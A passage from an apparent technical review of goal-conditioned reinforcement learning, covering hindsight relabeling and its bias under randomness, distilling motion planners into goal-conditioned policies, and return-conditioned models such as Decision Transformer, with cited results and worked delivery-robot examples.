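| Robot arm, 3×3 button puzzle | 2 | 95 | 3 | 12 |
| Robot arm, four cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Value-based methods usually did better than imitation, but none was best everywhere, and Q-learning did much worse than imitation in the third task. The gap between value-based methods and imitation doesn't directly measure how much each method uses its goal, because many tasks require the agent to combine parts of different recordings, which plain imitation does poorly even when it uses the goal.

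GCIVL, a popular way of learning values, compares successive states without looking at the action and gives extra weight to transitions that turned out well. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) explains that this makes it too optimistic when outcomes are partly random, because it cannot separate luck from a good choice. Park and colleagues tested this with a maze whose teleporters sometimes lead to a dead end. When steering a simple point, the hierarchical method built on GCIVL had a success rate of 58% in an ordinary maze of the same size but only 18% in the teleporter maze. GCIVL with an ordinary policy scored 45% in both, so the bias does not always matter in practice.

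Distant goals are also difficult, because discounting shrinks the differences in value that the policy relies on. With γ = 0.99, a place 500 steps from the goal has a value of about 0.0066, and one 502 steps away has about 0.0064. An error of 0.0002 can reverse the choice between them. Values for distant goals also depend on estimates for nearer ones, which may be wrong. Always taking the maximum favors estimates that are too high.

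*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) reduces this problem by repeatedly splitting each recorded trip at its midpoint and learning the shortest pieces first. The value of the whole trip is the product of the values of its two halves, much as J linked the two parts of each trip in the small table. A trip of 1,000 steps then needs about 10 levels of estimates, compared with up to 1,000 for the standard method. A second training objective finds shortcuts between recordings. On five of OGBench's hardest long-distance tasks, the method raised the best average score from 55 to 64. The method assumes that nothing in the environment is random.

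Networks can also misjudge how far a place is from the goal. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that GCIVL with a standard network gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with a maze wall in between. A delivery robot with this fault would drive toward the correct depot but get stuck behind a wall.

Much deeper networks can correct this error. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used contrastive reinforcement learning, a method from *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The network learns to pick out which of many states the agent reached later in the same episode. Like a two-stream UVFA, it computes one vector for the current state and action and another for the goal, and the distance between them indicates how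 promising the action is. In one maze, a 4-layer network relied on straight-line distance, while a 64-layer network followed the corridors. Deeper networks performed 2 to 50 times better than 4-layer networks across a range of tasks, and gains in one maze continued up to 1,024 layers.

Wang and colleagues also trained networks on start and goal pairs at most 3 units apart, then tested them on new pairs 4 to 6 units apart. Networks with 4 layers reached only the nearest test goal, while those with 64 layers sometimes reached the farthest. The agents in these experiments collected their own experience, but in early tests on OGBench's fixed recordings, extra depth gave little or no benefit.

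Contrastive learning is designed for target states and does not naturally handle a predicate such as "next to a furnace", which many different states satisfy. Matthews and colleagues' method does handle predicates. It outputs values for all 512 Craftax goals at once, which makes updating every goal over 250 times faster than processing them one at a time. But most of the network then runs without information about which goal the agent is pursuing, and results on easy goals were sometimes worse. They got better results by using this network to train a second one that receives the goal at the start.

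Training on many goals may also teach a network more than its goal input lets an operator use. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) proved that exact values for enough different goals determine where every action leads. Using only four goals, they extracted a model of the arm's movement from an agent that had learned to move a simulated arm to target positions. They then used this model to train new policies that were nearly optimal at reaching target speeds. An operator could not have asked the original agent for a speed, because its goal input could only describe positions.

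## Relabeling recorded behavior with the goals it reached

A value function can learn how to reach a goal only if the training data includes attempts that reach it. When the goal is an exact place or arrangement of objects, an untrained agent almost never gets there. Nearly every recorded step then has the same reward, so the network cannot learn which actions are better. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced Hindsight Experience Replay (HER), which treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another. Suppose the delivery robot sets out for B, turns left at J while exploring, and ends up at A. The trip failed to reach B, but it is a good example of how to reach A.

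### The algorithm

HER repeats four steps:

1. Choose a goal g and let the policy act for it, with some random exploration.
2. Store every step of the episode with g as its goal and the reward for g.
3. Choose one or more substitute goals g′, usually from the states that the episode reached. Store every step again for each g′, with the reward recomputed for g′.
4. Train the value function on a random sample of the stored steps.

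HER thus uses the left turn at J twice, once for goal B with a reward of 0 and once for goal A with a reward of 1. Kaelbling's all-goals updating would reuse the turn similarly, but for every place in the building, while HER does so only for the original goal and the substitutes.

The robot was heading for B when it made the turn, so the record for A does not come from a policy pursuing A. HER therefore needs an off-policy learning method, such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions that a different policy chose.

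HER also assumes that the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not what those actions do. Suppose depot B's door unlocked only for deliveries to B. If HER relabeled a trip through that door with a room beyond it as the goal, the robot would learn to reach the room through a door that is locked whenever that room is its goal.

The other assumption is that a program can compute, for any state, a goal that the state satisfies. This is trivial when goals are positions, but harder when a state can satisfy many goals at once, as in Craftax, or when the goal is a sentence.

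The copies that keep the original goal are still useful. *SUN* (2026), an exploration method, needs examples of both reached and missed goals. Early in training, almost all the copies with the original goal are misses, and relabeling supplies the successes.

### Flipping bits and pushing boxes

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested HER on a puzzle in which the agent has n steps to turn a row of n zeros and ones into a target row, flipping one bit per step. The reward is −1 for every step until the row matches. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so random flipping almost never produces the target. DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits without HER and up to 50 with it. The agent could have visited only a tiny fraction of the 50-bit rows, so the network must have learned a general rule, presumably to flip whichever bits differ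 from the target.

They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target out of reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was close enough to the target. DDPG alone, an off-policy method for continuous movements, could not learn any of the tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting new states helped a little with sliding. With HER, DDPG solved all three tasks almost perfectly, though half of the training episodes for lifting began with the box already in the gripper. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in all 5 after retraining with noise added to its observations.

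HER helped even when only one target mattered, and training on many targets was faster than training on that one alone. Rewards based on the object's distance from the target, a common alternative to relabeling, failed on all three tasks with or without HER. In some runs the robot learned not to touch the box because a clumsy push would lower its reward.

### Choosing the substitute goal

The simplest substitute is the episode's final state. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared it with three strategies that choose k substitute goals for each step:

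| Strategy | Where the substitute goals come from |
|---|---|
| Final | the last state of the episode |
| Future | random states later in the same episode |
| Episode | random states anywhere in the same episode |
| Random | random states from all of training so far |

"Future" worked best, with k equal to 4 or 8, and was the only strategy that nearly solved sliding. Every strategy except "random" nearly solved pushing and lifting. This makes sense because a later state in the same episode is something the action helped bring about, while a state from another episode is usually just another missed goal. Performance fell when k exceeded 8 because too little of the data still had its original goal.

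If the goal is a reward function, such as a trade-off between speed and noise, there may be no state to substitute. Li and colleagues draw random reward functions from the family, rank the new episode against past episodes under each one, and relabel it with the function under which it ranks highest. A slow, quiet delivery would become an example of what to do when quiet matters more than speed. Comparing ranks is better than comparing total rewards because some reward functions give high totals to almost any behavior. In their tests, this method reached higher final performance than other methods, with as little as 20% of the experience.

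### When luck decides the outcome

Suppose a faulty freight elevator takes the robot to B in one step with probability 0.2 and otherwise leaves it in the basement for the rest of the episode. A ramp always leads to B, but it is slow, so its discounted value is 0.3. The elevator's true value is 0.2, so the robot should take the ramp.

Suppose the robot takes the elevator N times, heading for B each time. HER stores each ride twice, once with B as the goal and once with the place where the ride ended as the goal.

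| Records of elevator rides | Labeled B | Labeled B and reached B |
|---|---|---|
| Original copies | N | 0.2N |
| Relabeled copies that ended at B | 0.2N | 0.2N |
| Relabeled copies that ended in the basement | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.2N | 0.4N |

Among the records labeled B, the elevator succeeds in 0.4N of 1.2N, so it appears to be worth 0.33. Every ramp trip succeeds, so the extra copies leave the ramp's estimate at 0.3. The robot therefore learns to take the elevator. More relabeling makes this worse. With four relabeled copies per ride, the elevator would appear to be worth 0.56.

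Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call this a survivorship bias. A relabeled copy always counts as a success for its new goal, so failures to reach B appear only among the original copies. In one of their simulations, a car trained with HER learned to run a red light. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, built an extreme case by adding an action that moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there. They prove that HER overestimates this action for every goal and from every state where the agent can still move. In their experiments, the agent learned to choose it every time.

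Blier and Ollivier also prove that the bias disappears in deterministic environments, where each action in a given situation has only one possible result. To learn the value of an action a in situation s for a goal g, training should average over the next states s′, weighting each by how often it really occurs. HER chooses g from what happened after s′, so the records for g contain too many of the next states that lead to it. In the example, the elevator reaches B in a third of the records labeled B, but the correct share is a fifth.

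If action a always leads from state s to the same next state s′, no next state can be overrepresented. Relabeling still affects how often each combination of state, action and goal appears, but this only changes how much weight training gives to errors on each combination. The correct values have no error on any combination, so they remain the solution. The proof requires that the agent can reach every state from every other and that it sometimes tries every action while exploring.

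### Correcting the bias

In a chancy environment, an engineer can correct the estimate by weighting the records. USHER uses

W = f(g | s, a) / [α f(g | s, a) + (1 − α) f(g | s′)].

Here f(g | s, a) is the probability that relabeling assigns goal g after action a in situation s, and f(g | s′) is the same probability given the next state s′. The number α is the share of records for g whose goal was set without regard to the outcome.

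For the elevator, α = N/(1.2N) = 5/6 and f(B | s, a) = 0.2. If the ride reaches B, f(B | s′) = 1, so W = 0.6. If it ends in the basement, f(B | s′) = 0, so W = 1.2. The weighted successes are 0.4N × 0.6 = 0.24N, and the weighted failures are 0.8N × 1.2 = 0.96N. The estimate is therefore 0.24N/(0.24N + 0.96N) = 0.2, the elevator's true value.

Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so USHER trains the network to estimate them along with the values. It also adds some goals drawn at random from all possible goals, because no weighting could correct the estimate if the data contained no failures.

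Schramm and colleagues tested USHER on a simulated robot that threw a ball at a target, with a 50% chance of wind. USHER succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 55% for HER. On a physical robot whose shorter route was sometimes blocked, USHER reached 6 of 10 goals and HER reached 4. USHER matched HER on deterministic arm tasks, but needed about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update. Its guarantee holds only if the state contains everything that affects what happens next. Blier and Ollivier had earlier removed the bias by dropping relabeling, but their method could not learn a pushing task that HER solves easily.

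### Imitating relabeled episodes

A relabeled episode can also serve as a demonstration. If the robot turned left at J and later reached A, then left is a plausible action for reaching A from J. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019) builds a method on this idea, goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL). The agent acts, relabels its episodes with the goals they reached, and trains the policy to give the recorded actions high probability:

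maximize the average of log π(a | s, g) over the relabeled steps.

It then collects new episodes with the improved policy and repeats the process. The method needs no value function, hand-written reward or expert, and it often did better than more complex methods. Its main weakness is exploration, which comes mostly from randomness in the policy's actions.

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a family of methods that includes GCSL. They prove that the policy converges to the best one in deterministic environments and comes close in nearly deterministic ones. In other environments, a tiny change in the environment can suddenly change how often the policy reaches its goal. Their analysis covers environments with finitely many states and assumes unlimited data.

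Imitation can even make a good policy worse. Suppose the robot already takes the ramp whenever its goal is B and the elevator whenever its goal is the basement, and it makes 100 trips of each kind. About 20 of the elevator rides happen to stop at B. After relabeling, 120 trips count as demonstrations of how to reach B, and 20 of them use the elevator. A policy that imitates them takes the elevator one time in six when its goal is B, and its success rate at reaching B falls from 100% to about 87%. Comparing the two routes with an accurate value function, instead of copying both, would avoid this. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that this kind of imitation does not necessarily improve the policy, and gives a simple modification that does, under some assumptions.

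Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GCHR*, found that methods that only imitate relabeled episodes were very sensitive to random noise in a robot arm's actions. Models that take a target return have a similar problem with luck. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) adds negative feedback to GCSL so that the agent also learns from its failures.

### Newer methods

Recent work gets more out of each episode or extends relabeling to goals that a program cannot easily compute.

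GCHR adds two training objectives to HER. The first trains the policy to imitate the relabeled actions, as in GCSL. The second pulls the policy toward a mixture of the actions it would take for other goals that the episode visited, since a place on the way to one goal may also be on the way to another. The second objective contributed more. On a simulated pushing task, the full method succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 9.4% for the same base learner with HER alone. On a robot-hand task, the full method succeeded 75.5% of the time, compared with 17.6% for HER alone. Andrychowicz and colleagues had nearly solved pushing with HER. Its low score here probably reflects shorter training, since each epoch had 2,000 steps, compared with 800 whole episodes in the original work.

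The all-goals Craftax network of Matthews and colleagues needs no substitute goals, and updating every goal made training only 34% slower than updating one. On Craftax, HER improved their base learner only slightly, while the all-goals network improved it a lot. But on a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, HER did better than the all-goals network alone. The all-goals network also needs a finite list of goals, so an engineer has to divide a continuous space such as a map into a grid.

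Relabeling is harder when the goal is a sentence, because a recording of a robot does not come with the instruction it happened to satisfy. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, use a pretrained vision-language model to supply that instruction. They train vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. Their base method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same instruction and reinforces the better ones, so the policy learns nothing when every attempt fails.

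When most attempts fail, the vision-language model takes a recording of one failure and writes an instruction for what the robot did, such as "put the tape in the bowl". It then evaluates every attempt in the group against the new instruction. It can also answer that the robot did nothing meaningful or that an attempt's success is unclear. Removing either option made the method less effective.

On simulated tasks with changed instructions, the method matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth as many attempts. On a physical arm, the starting policy never succeeded at putting a green container in a bowl. After 160 attempts, relabeling had raised its success rate to 56%, compared with 22% for GRPO alone.

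*AgentHER* (2026) similarly relabels failed runs by language-model agents. One model writes a new user request that the run would have fulfilled, and a second model checks every claim in the request against the record of the run.

### What relabeling adds to goal-following

Relabeling pairs each situation with many goals. A 50-step trip with one goal gives 50 pairs of situation and goal, but pairing each step with every place the robot reached later gives up to 1,275. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits much of HER's success to this variety.

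Pairing each situation with more goals does not guarantee that the policy will use its goal input. Relabeling the month of deliveries to A gives J many new goals, such as each point along the left corridor, but the recorded action at J is still always left, so a policy can imitate these records without using the goal.

The trips that went wrong are the useful ones. If the robot once turned right at J by mistake and ended up at B, relabeling turns that trip into an example of turning right at J when the goal is B. With this example and the left turns toward A, the training data includes a case where the correct action depends on the goal.

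Experiments by Xu and colleagues show this effect. Their physical robot's starting policy often grabbed the tape whatever the instruction. GRPO could only count these attempts as failures, whereas relabeling paired them with instructions about tape. In a simulated task, "close the microwave", the policy at first often went for a mug, but it no longer did so once its success rate had reached 94%. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions among groups of attempts while keeping the movements and rewards the same, success fell from 94% to 0%. The gain therefore depended on matching each instruction to what the robot had done.

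Relabeling cannot create examples of behavior that never happened. *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025) points out that HER learns only about goals along the paths the agent took, which cover a smaller share of the goal space as that space grows. Xu and colleagues report the same limitation when a robot keeps repeating one mistake. A network may still generalize to goals that nobody reached, as it did in the 50-bit puzzle, but that puzzle has a simple rule that works for every target, and navigating a building does not. If no recorded trip went to the new depot, the examples have to come from more exploration or a planner.

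## Copying a planner's choices with the goal attached

A planner can supply examples that no recording contains. If nobody has ever delivered to depot C, an engineer can place a simulated robot at J, set the goal to C and record which way the planner turns. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Sample situations s, such as places in the building with different doors closed.
2. Sample several goals g for each situation.
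3. Have the planner solve every pair (s, g) and record its action a.
4. Train the policy π(s, g) to give these actions high probability.
5. Run the policy, query the planner again in the situations the policy reaches, add the answers to the data and return to step 4.

Without step 5, small errors add up. If the robot drifts toward a wall that the planner always kept clear of, the training data has no example of how to recover, so the next action is likely to be worse. The usual fix is DAgger, which *Harnessing Reinforcement Learning for Neural Motion Planning* (2019) describes for goal-conditioned policies. DAgger runs the policy, has an expert label each visited state with the right action, and adds these examples to the training data. In early rounds the expert shares control because the policy is still unreliable (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). When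 the expert is a planner, the engineer can also run it from the same state with other goals.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without human games, also trained a fast policy on the results of search. Its objective was always to win, so the policy needed only the board position as input. It had no input for requesting a different goal, such as the close game a strong player might want with a beginner. Training a policy that also takes a goal as input requires the planner to work out a separate answer for each goal.

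### PIG: learning from nearer goals

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023), in *Imitating Graph-Based Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, cite AlphaGo Zero as a forerunner of their method, PIG. In their hardest tasks, a simulated four-legged robot learns to cross mazes by trial and error, with hindsight relabeling. The planner builds a map from up to 400 well-spaced places that the robot has visited. It links places that the value function estimates to be close together, then finds the shortest path l₁, l₂, …, l_N from the robot's position l₁ to the goal l_N = g.

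An earlier method, mapping state space (MSS), uses this path only to steer. It gives the policy the next place, l₂, as its goal and replans at every step. PIG also trains the policy on the path, by adding a loss for each recorded situation s:

L_PIG = the average over k = 2, …, N of ‖π(s, g) − π(s, l_k)‖².

Training holds π(s, l_k) fixed as a target, so the policy's action for the distant goal moves toward its actions for the subgoals. The policy thus learns from its own behavior on easier goals, which the planner chooses.

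The justification is optimal substructure, the property that any part of a shortest path is itself a shortest path between its endpoints. If the best route from the lobby to B passes through J, the first step toward J is also a good first step toward B. The policy is more likely to have learned the step toward J correctly, because J is nearer. But the argument requires J to be on a best route, and PIG's map relies on distance estimates that may be wrong early in training.

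L_PIG cannot teach a policy to use its goal, because a policy that ignores g takes the same action for every goal, which makes the loss exactly zero. The policy has to learn the differences between goals from the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, to which PIG adds λ·L_PIG. Kim and colleagues found that too large a λ hurts performance because L_PIG then overwhelms the reinforcement learning loss.

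In a large U-shaped maze, MSS with PIG succeeded 57.41% of the time after a million steps, compared with 19.08% for MSS alone. Hindsight relabeling without a planner never succeeded. In smaller tests, training the policy toward the actions it currently chooses for subgoals worked better than training it to imitate recorded actions, the method GCSL uses.

Both MSS and PIG used the planner in the main comparison. Kim and colleagues then removed the planner and gave the policy the final goal directly. The PIG policy could still reach the goal, and in the large maze, after about 500,000 training steps, it did better without a planner than MSS did with one. The policy had therefore learned some of the planner's route-finding. However, each maze test used only the most difficult start and goal, so the results are weak evidence of how well the policy switches between goals.

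### Neural MP: a motion planner's solutions in a million scenes

Dalal and colleagues applied distillation on a much larger scale. They generated a million simulated scenes with shelves, cabinets, microwaves and everyday objects, and collected a million robot arm paths from the planner AIT*. This took about 3.5 days on 2,000 processors. The planner had the exact location of every obstacle, while the policy received a cloud of 3D points like those from depth cameras. When the planner stopped short of its target, they relabeled the path's goal as the position it had reached.

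On unfamiliar simulated shelves and bins, success rose steadily with more data, from 15% with 1,000 paths to 50% with 10,000, 65% with 100,000 and 80% with a million.

Dalal and colleagues then tested the policy on 64 real-world tasks in environments absent from training. They report gains of 23, 17 and 79 percentage points over planners based on sampling, optimization and neural networks. These gains match the results for the 48 tasks in which the robot's hand was empty:

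| Method | Success on 48 tasks |
|---|---|
| AIT* with 80 seconds to plan | 72.92% |
| cuRobo, an optimization-based planner | 79.17% |
| MπNets, an earlier neural planner | 16.67% |
| Neural MP, policy alone | 66.67% |
| Neural MP with run-time correction | 95.83% |

The run-time correction samples 100 paths from the policy, predicts where each would hit something, and executes one with the fewest predicted collisions. This raises planning time from about 1 second to about 4. Without the correction, the policy did worse than both AIT* and cuRobo. On the other 16 tasks, in which the robot held an object, the correction raised success from 31% to 81%. It checks only for collisions, so it would not fix a policy that headed for the wrong target.

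How the network received the goal also affected its performance. Neural MP receives its target both as joint angles and as a cloud of points showing the arm in its final pose. Removing the joint angles reduced performance by 65%, even though the points still contained the goal.

### Cheaper ways to correct the policy

Querying a planner at every step of every simulation can take too much computation. *Deep Reactive Policy* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a simple controller that is given the exact position of each obstacle and adjusts the motion that a frozen copy of the policy outputs. The policy then learns from the adjusted motion. In scenes without moving obstacles, this raised the success rate from 58.25% to 84.60%, compared with 50.59% for Neural MP.

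In another test, an obstacle covered the goal, and the arm had to stop as close to the goal as possible. Neural MP scored 0%, and so did cuRobo, the planner that Yang and colleagues used to generate their training data. Their own policy scored 66.67% because they had gone beyond copying the planner, adding blocked goals to the training and cutting the planner's paths short before the obstacle.

In *MoMa-NMP*, Kan, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the method to an arm on a moving base that crosses whole rooms, training on 6.7 million paths. As with Neural MP, the form of the goal mattered. Adding the difference between the hand's current and target poses raised success from 27.5% to 64.8%, though the network could have computed it from its other inputs. Correction then raised success to 87.0%, with no planner at run time.

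These policies appear to follow their goals. A version that copied the planner's original motions reached the goal region in 99.7% of simulated scenes if collisions are ignored, though it succeeded in only 47.0%. On a real robot, the full method succeeded in 62 of 80 trials, and all 18 failures were collisions.

Kan and colleagues' controller would be less useful for a policy that did not use its goal, because it follows the frozen policy's direction until the hand is within 10 centimeters of the target. It can prevent a scrape against the wall at J, but it would not correct a left turn when the goal is B. To correct that turn, the engineer has to query a planner that takes the goal as input.

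*Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's entire trip with the planner's. A simulated robot searches several rooms for a hint, then has to go to the marker the hint describes. If the policy succeeds and its trip is at most 10% longer than the planner's, the policy's trip becomes training data; otherwise the planner's trip does.

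The distilled policy succeeded more than 90% of the time, compared with at most 5% for ordinary reinforcement learning, though each method had only one training run. One of the reinforcement learning agents found the hint almost every time, but it did not use the goal it had received or learn to choose the right marker.

### How many goals for each situation

Planner queries take a lot of compute, so the engineer has to choose between covering more situations and covering more goals in each one. He et al. used 24 goals per situation, while Dalal et al. planned roughly one path per scene. More scenes give the policy practice with more layouts. Using more goals per situation shows the policy directly which actions should change with the goal, and prevents it from predicting the action from the situation alone.

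Suppose the building has ten depots, eight to the left of J and two to the right. If the engineer draws m goals at random for J, the chance that the data contains both turns is 1 − 0.8^m − 0.2^m:

| Goals drawn for J | Chance that both turns appear |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 83% |
| 24 | over 99% |

An engineer who knows the building can get the same contrast with two queries, one for a depot on each side. Extra goals in the same direction add little.

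Reversing a path is an easy way to pair each pose along it with two goals that call for opposite motions. Dalal and colleagues doubled their data this way. But their policy also takes the previous step as input, so it may be able to infer which way to go from the arm's current motion rather than from the goal.

The choice of training situations matters too. In a long corridor, almost every correct action is to keep going, so a policy can match the planner at most steps without making any decision well. Christoffersen and colleagues found that policies with access to their own history tended to continue whatever they were doing, so in training they gave extra weight to the steps where the planner switched tasks. The same approach would give extra weight to junctions for the delivery robot.

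### Copying actions or values

AlphaGo Zero trained its policy to match the search's move probabilities. A later method, SAVE, trained a network to predict the value that search assigned to each action. With a goal g as an added input, the choice is between training a policy π(s, g) and training an action-value function Q(s, a, g).

Actions are simpler to copy, and many motion planners return only a path, with no scores for the alternatives. But a planner may go over a box on one run and around it on the next, and a network that averages the two motions could hit the box. Neural MP avoids this by predicting a mixture of five possible motions, which worked better than predicting a single one.

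Values also record how much worse the other actions are. If the right corridor at J is blocked, a policy that copied only the best action has no information about the next best. However, the planner has to evaluate more options to provide these values.

### Keeping subgoals visible

A policy trained with PIG can choose movements directly from the final goal, without producing a subgoal that an operator could inspect. Christoffersen and colleagues keep an intermediate step. One network chooses a task from a short list, such as going to another room or checking a possible hint location, and a second controls the movement.

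A visible subgoal makes some errors easier to find. When the goal changes from A to B, an operator can check whether the chosen task has changed before the robot reaches J. If it has changed but the robot still turns left, the fault is in the movement network. However, somebody has to define the list of tasks, and the robot may miss a better route that does not fit the list. For this reason, PIG sometimes skips subgoals during training and execution. Skipping helped considerably in two simpler tasks but not much in an L-shaped maze.

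### What the policy loses without the planner

The longer a sampling-based planner runs, the more likely it is to find a path, if one exists. In Kan and colleagues' simulations, one such planner solved 9.2% of problems in 3 seconds and 81.0% in 60 seconds. A distilled policy cannot use extra time this way unless the engineer adds a search, as Dalal and colleagues did. In their 2026 review, *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators*, Soleymanzadeh, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues note that there is no guarantee that a neural planner will find a path or that the path will be the best one.

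The review also finds that these policies still often fail in settings unlike their training data. Moving one obstacle slightly can require a completely different route, and the policy has learned only the kinds of motion in its data. Kan and colleagues' robot often hit chairs, which were missing from its training scenes. Christoffersen and colleagues trained on buildings with 3 to 6 rooms, and success fell to 80% with 8 rooms, 50% with 12 and 36% with 18. Success was still above 60% when they replaced clear instructions with deliberately vague ones, such as describing a triangle as a capital A without the crossbar.

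In Kan and colleagues' 80 real-robot trials, the policy succeeded 77.5% of the time, compared with 28.8% and 21.3% for the two conventional planners. The planners planned only once, from the first camera view, while the policy kept responding to new images.

Soleymanzadeh and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example with a conventional safety system that monitors the neural planner and intervenes when necessary. A monitor that checks only for collisions would not stop the delivery robot from driving to the wrong depot.

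## Sequence models that take a target return or goal

A policy can also learn from recordings alone, without a planner or a value function, if the engineer treats control as a prediction problem. The engineer labels each recorded episode with what it achieved and trains a network to estimate

p(action | situation, outcome),

the probability that the recorded agent took an action, given the situation and how the episode turned out. At run time, an operator enters the outcome they want as though it had already happened, and the policy takes an action that was common in episodes with that outcome.

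GCSL, the imitation method described earlier, uses the places the agent reached as labels. The label can also be a return, the total reward of an episode. Any task with a reward then provides labels, but using returns also changes what an operator can request.

### Reward as an input

Upside-down reinforcement learning, which Schmidhuber introduced in 2019, takes the desired reward as an input and outputs an action, whereas value-based methods predict future reward from situations and actions. Štrupl and colleagues describe the input as a command with two parts, a goal and a horizon, which is the number of steps available to reach the goal. The goal can be anything that a program can compute from the final state, such as a place, or a return if the state includes a running total of the reward so far.

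*Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) proposed a closely related method at about the same time. They reasoned that an episode with a mediocre return is still a good example of how to earn that return. For example, if the delivery robot earned 40 points in a shift, its actions show how to earn 40 points.

Their algorithm picks a target return, runs the policy and labels each step with the return that actually followed. It then retrains the policy on the recent data and moves the next targets toward the highest returns so far. The policy can improve only if the network generalizes to returns somewhat higher than those in the data. Some variants performed well, but Kumar and colleagues reported that they were still significantly behind the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the time.

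### Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to fixed recordings, using a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. They write each episode as a sequence

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …,

where s and a are the situation and action at each step and R̂ is the return-to-go, the reward still to come. If an episode earned rewards of 10, 20 and 30, its returns-to-go are 60, 50 and 30. The network receives the most recent steps and learns to predict the next action.

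At run time, the future rewards are unknown, so the operator supplies the first return-to-go. Suppose the robot earns 10 points per delivery and the operator asks for 100:

1. The network receives 100 and the current situation, and outputs an action.
2. The robot completes a delivery and earns 10.
3. The program subtracts the reward from the target, which leaves 90.
4. The network receives 90, the new situation and the recent history, and outputs the next action.

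This repeats until the episode ends. After a step that earns nothing, the input stays the same.

In one test, Chen and colleagues used an environment with three rooms. The agent could pick up a key in the first, had to cross the second, and earned a reward at a door in the third only if it had the key. The training data was 10,000 random walks, which succeed about 3% of the time in this task. Given a target return of 1, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% for CQL, a value-based method, and 1.6% for plain imitation.

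However, imitating only the successful walks worked just as well, at 95.1%. Results were also similar on simulated robot tasks, where Decision Transformer averaged 56.1 points and imitation of the best 10% of the data averaged 56.7. If an operator always wants the highest return, the target may do little more than select the best recordings. The target helped more on Atari games with little data. In *Breakout*, for example, Decision Transformer scored 267.5, while imitation scored 138.9 with all the data and 28.5 with the best 10%.

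An operator can also vary the target, unlike a fixed selection of recordings. Chen and colleagues tried a wide range of targets and report that the return the policy collected was highly correlated with the target on every task. In *Pong* and on two simulated running robots, the returns almost matched the targets. In *Seaquest*, the policy responded to targets above the highest return in its data. These results are the original evidence that Decision Transformer uses its target, although later tests found policies that largely ignore theirs.

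The network also relied on earlier steps. When Chen and colleagues gave it only the current step, its score in *Pong* fell from 106.1 to 2.5, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. They suggest that the earlier steps help the network identify which of the recorded policies it is imitating.

A transformer isn't essential. Emmons and colleagues introduced the name RvS, for reinforcement learning via supervised learning, and used simple networks that take either a target return or a target state. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) reports that Emmons and colleagues found a two-layer network with enough regularization could outperform transformers with a fraction of the computation.

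### When asking for a return works

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what these methods learn from unlimited data. For a requested return R, the policy is

π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s),

where β is the policy that produced the recordings. It starts from how often the recorded agent took each action and adjusts this by how often the action led to R.

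They prove that the policy comes close to delivering R under three conditions:

- The environment is nearly deterministic. Each action in a given situation has one usual result, and the chance of any other is at most ε.
- The target is consistent, meaning that it falls by exactly the reward received, as in the loop above.
- The data cover the target. From every starting situation, at least a share α of the recorded episodes earned R.

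In an episode of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the policy's average return then falls short of the target by at most

ε(1/α + 2)H².

For H = 10, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the bound is 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If only 1% of the episodes earned R, the bound is 10.2, which exceeds the maximum return and so guarantees nothing. In a fully deterministic environment, the shortfall is zero for any return that occurs in the data. To get the best policy, the operator also has to set the target to the highest return that any policy can achieve.

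Choosing the target is harder when outcomes are random. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action always earns 10 and another has a 1% chance of earning 100 and otherwise earns nothing. If an operator enters 100, the highest return on record, the policy gambles every time and earns 1 on average, whereas a target of 10 would have earned 10.

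Coverage can be a problem even without randomness. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, the policy prefers the better first action only if the target is a return that fewer than one in 10^(H/2) episodes achieve, where H is the number of steps in an episode. With 20 steps, finding one such episode would take about 10 billion recordings. A value-based method needs examples of each step but not of the whole successful episode.

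They also built a simulated version of this problem, in which a point earned 1 per step inside a goal region and −1 in a ring around it. The recordings were random walks, which tend to spend more time in the ring than in the goal. Neither Decision Transformer nor RvS learned to earn a positive return. When the reward rose smoothly toward the goal, both performed well, though not as well as IQL, a value-based method.

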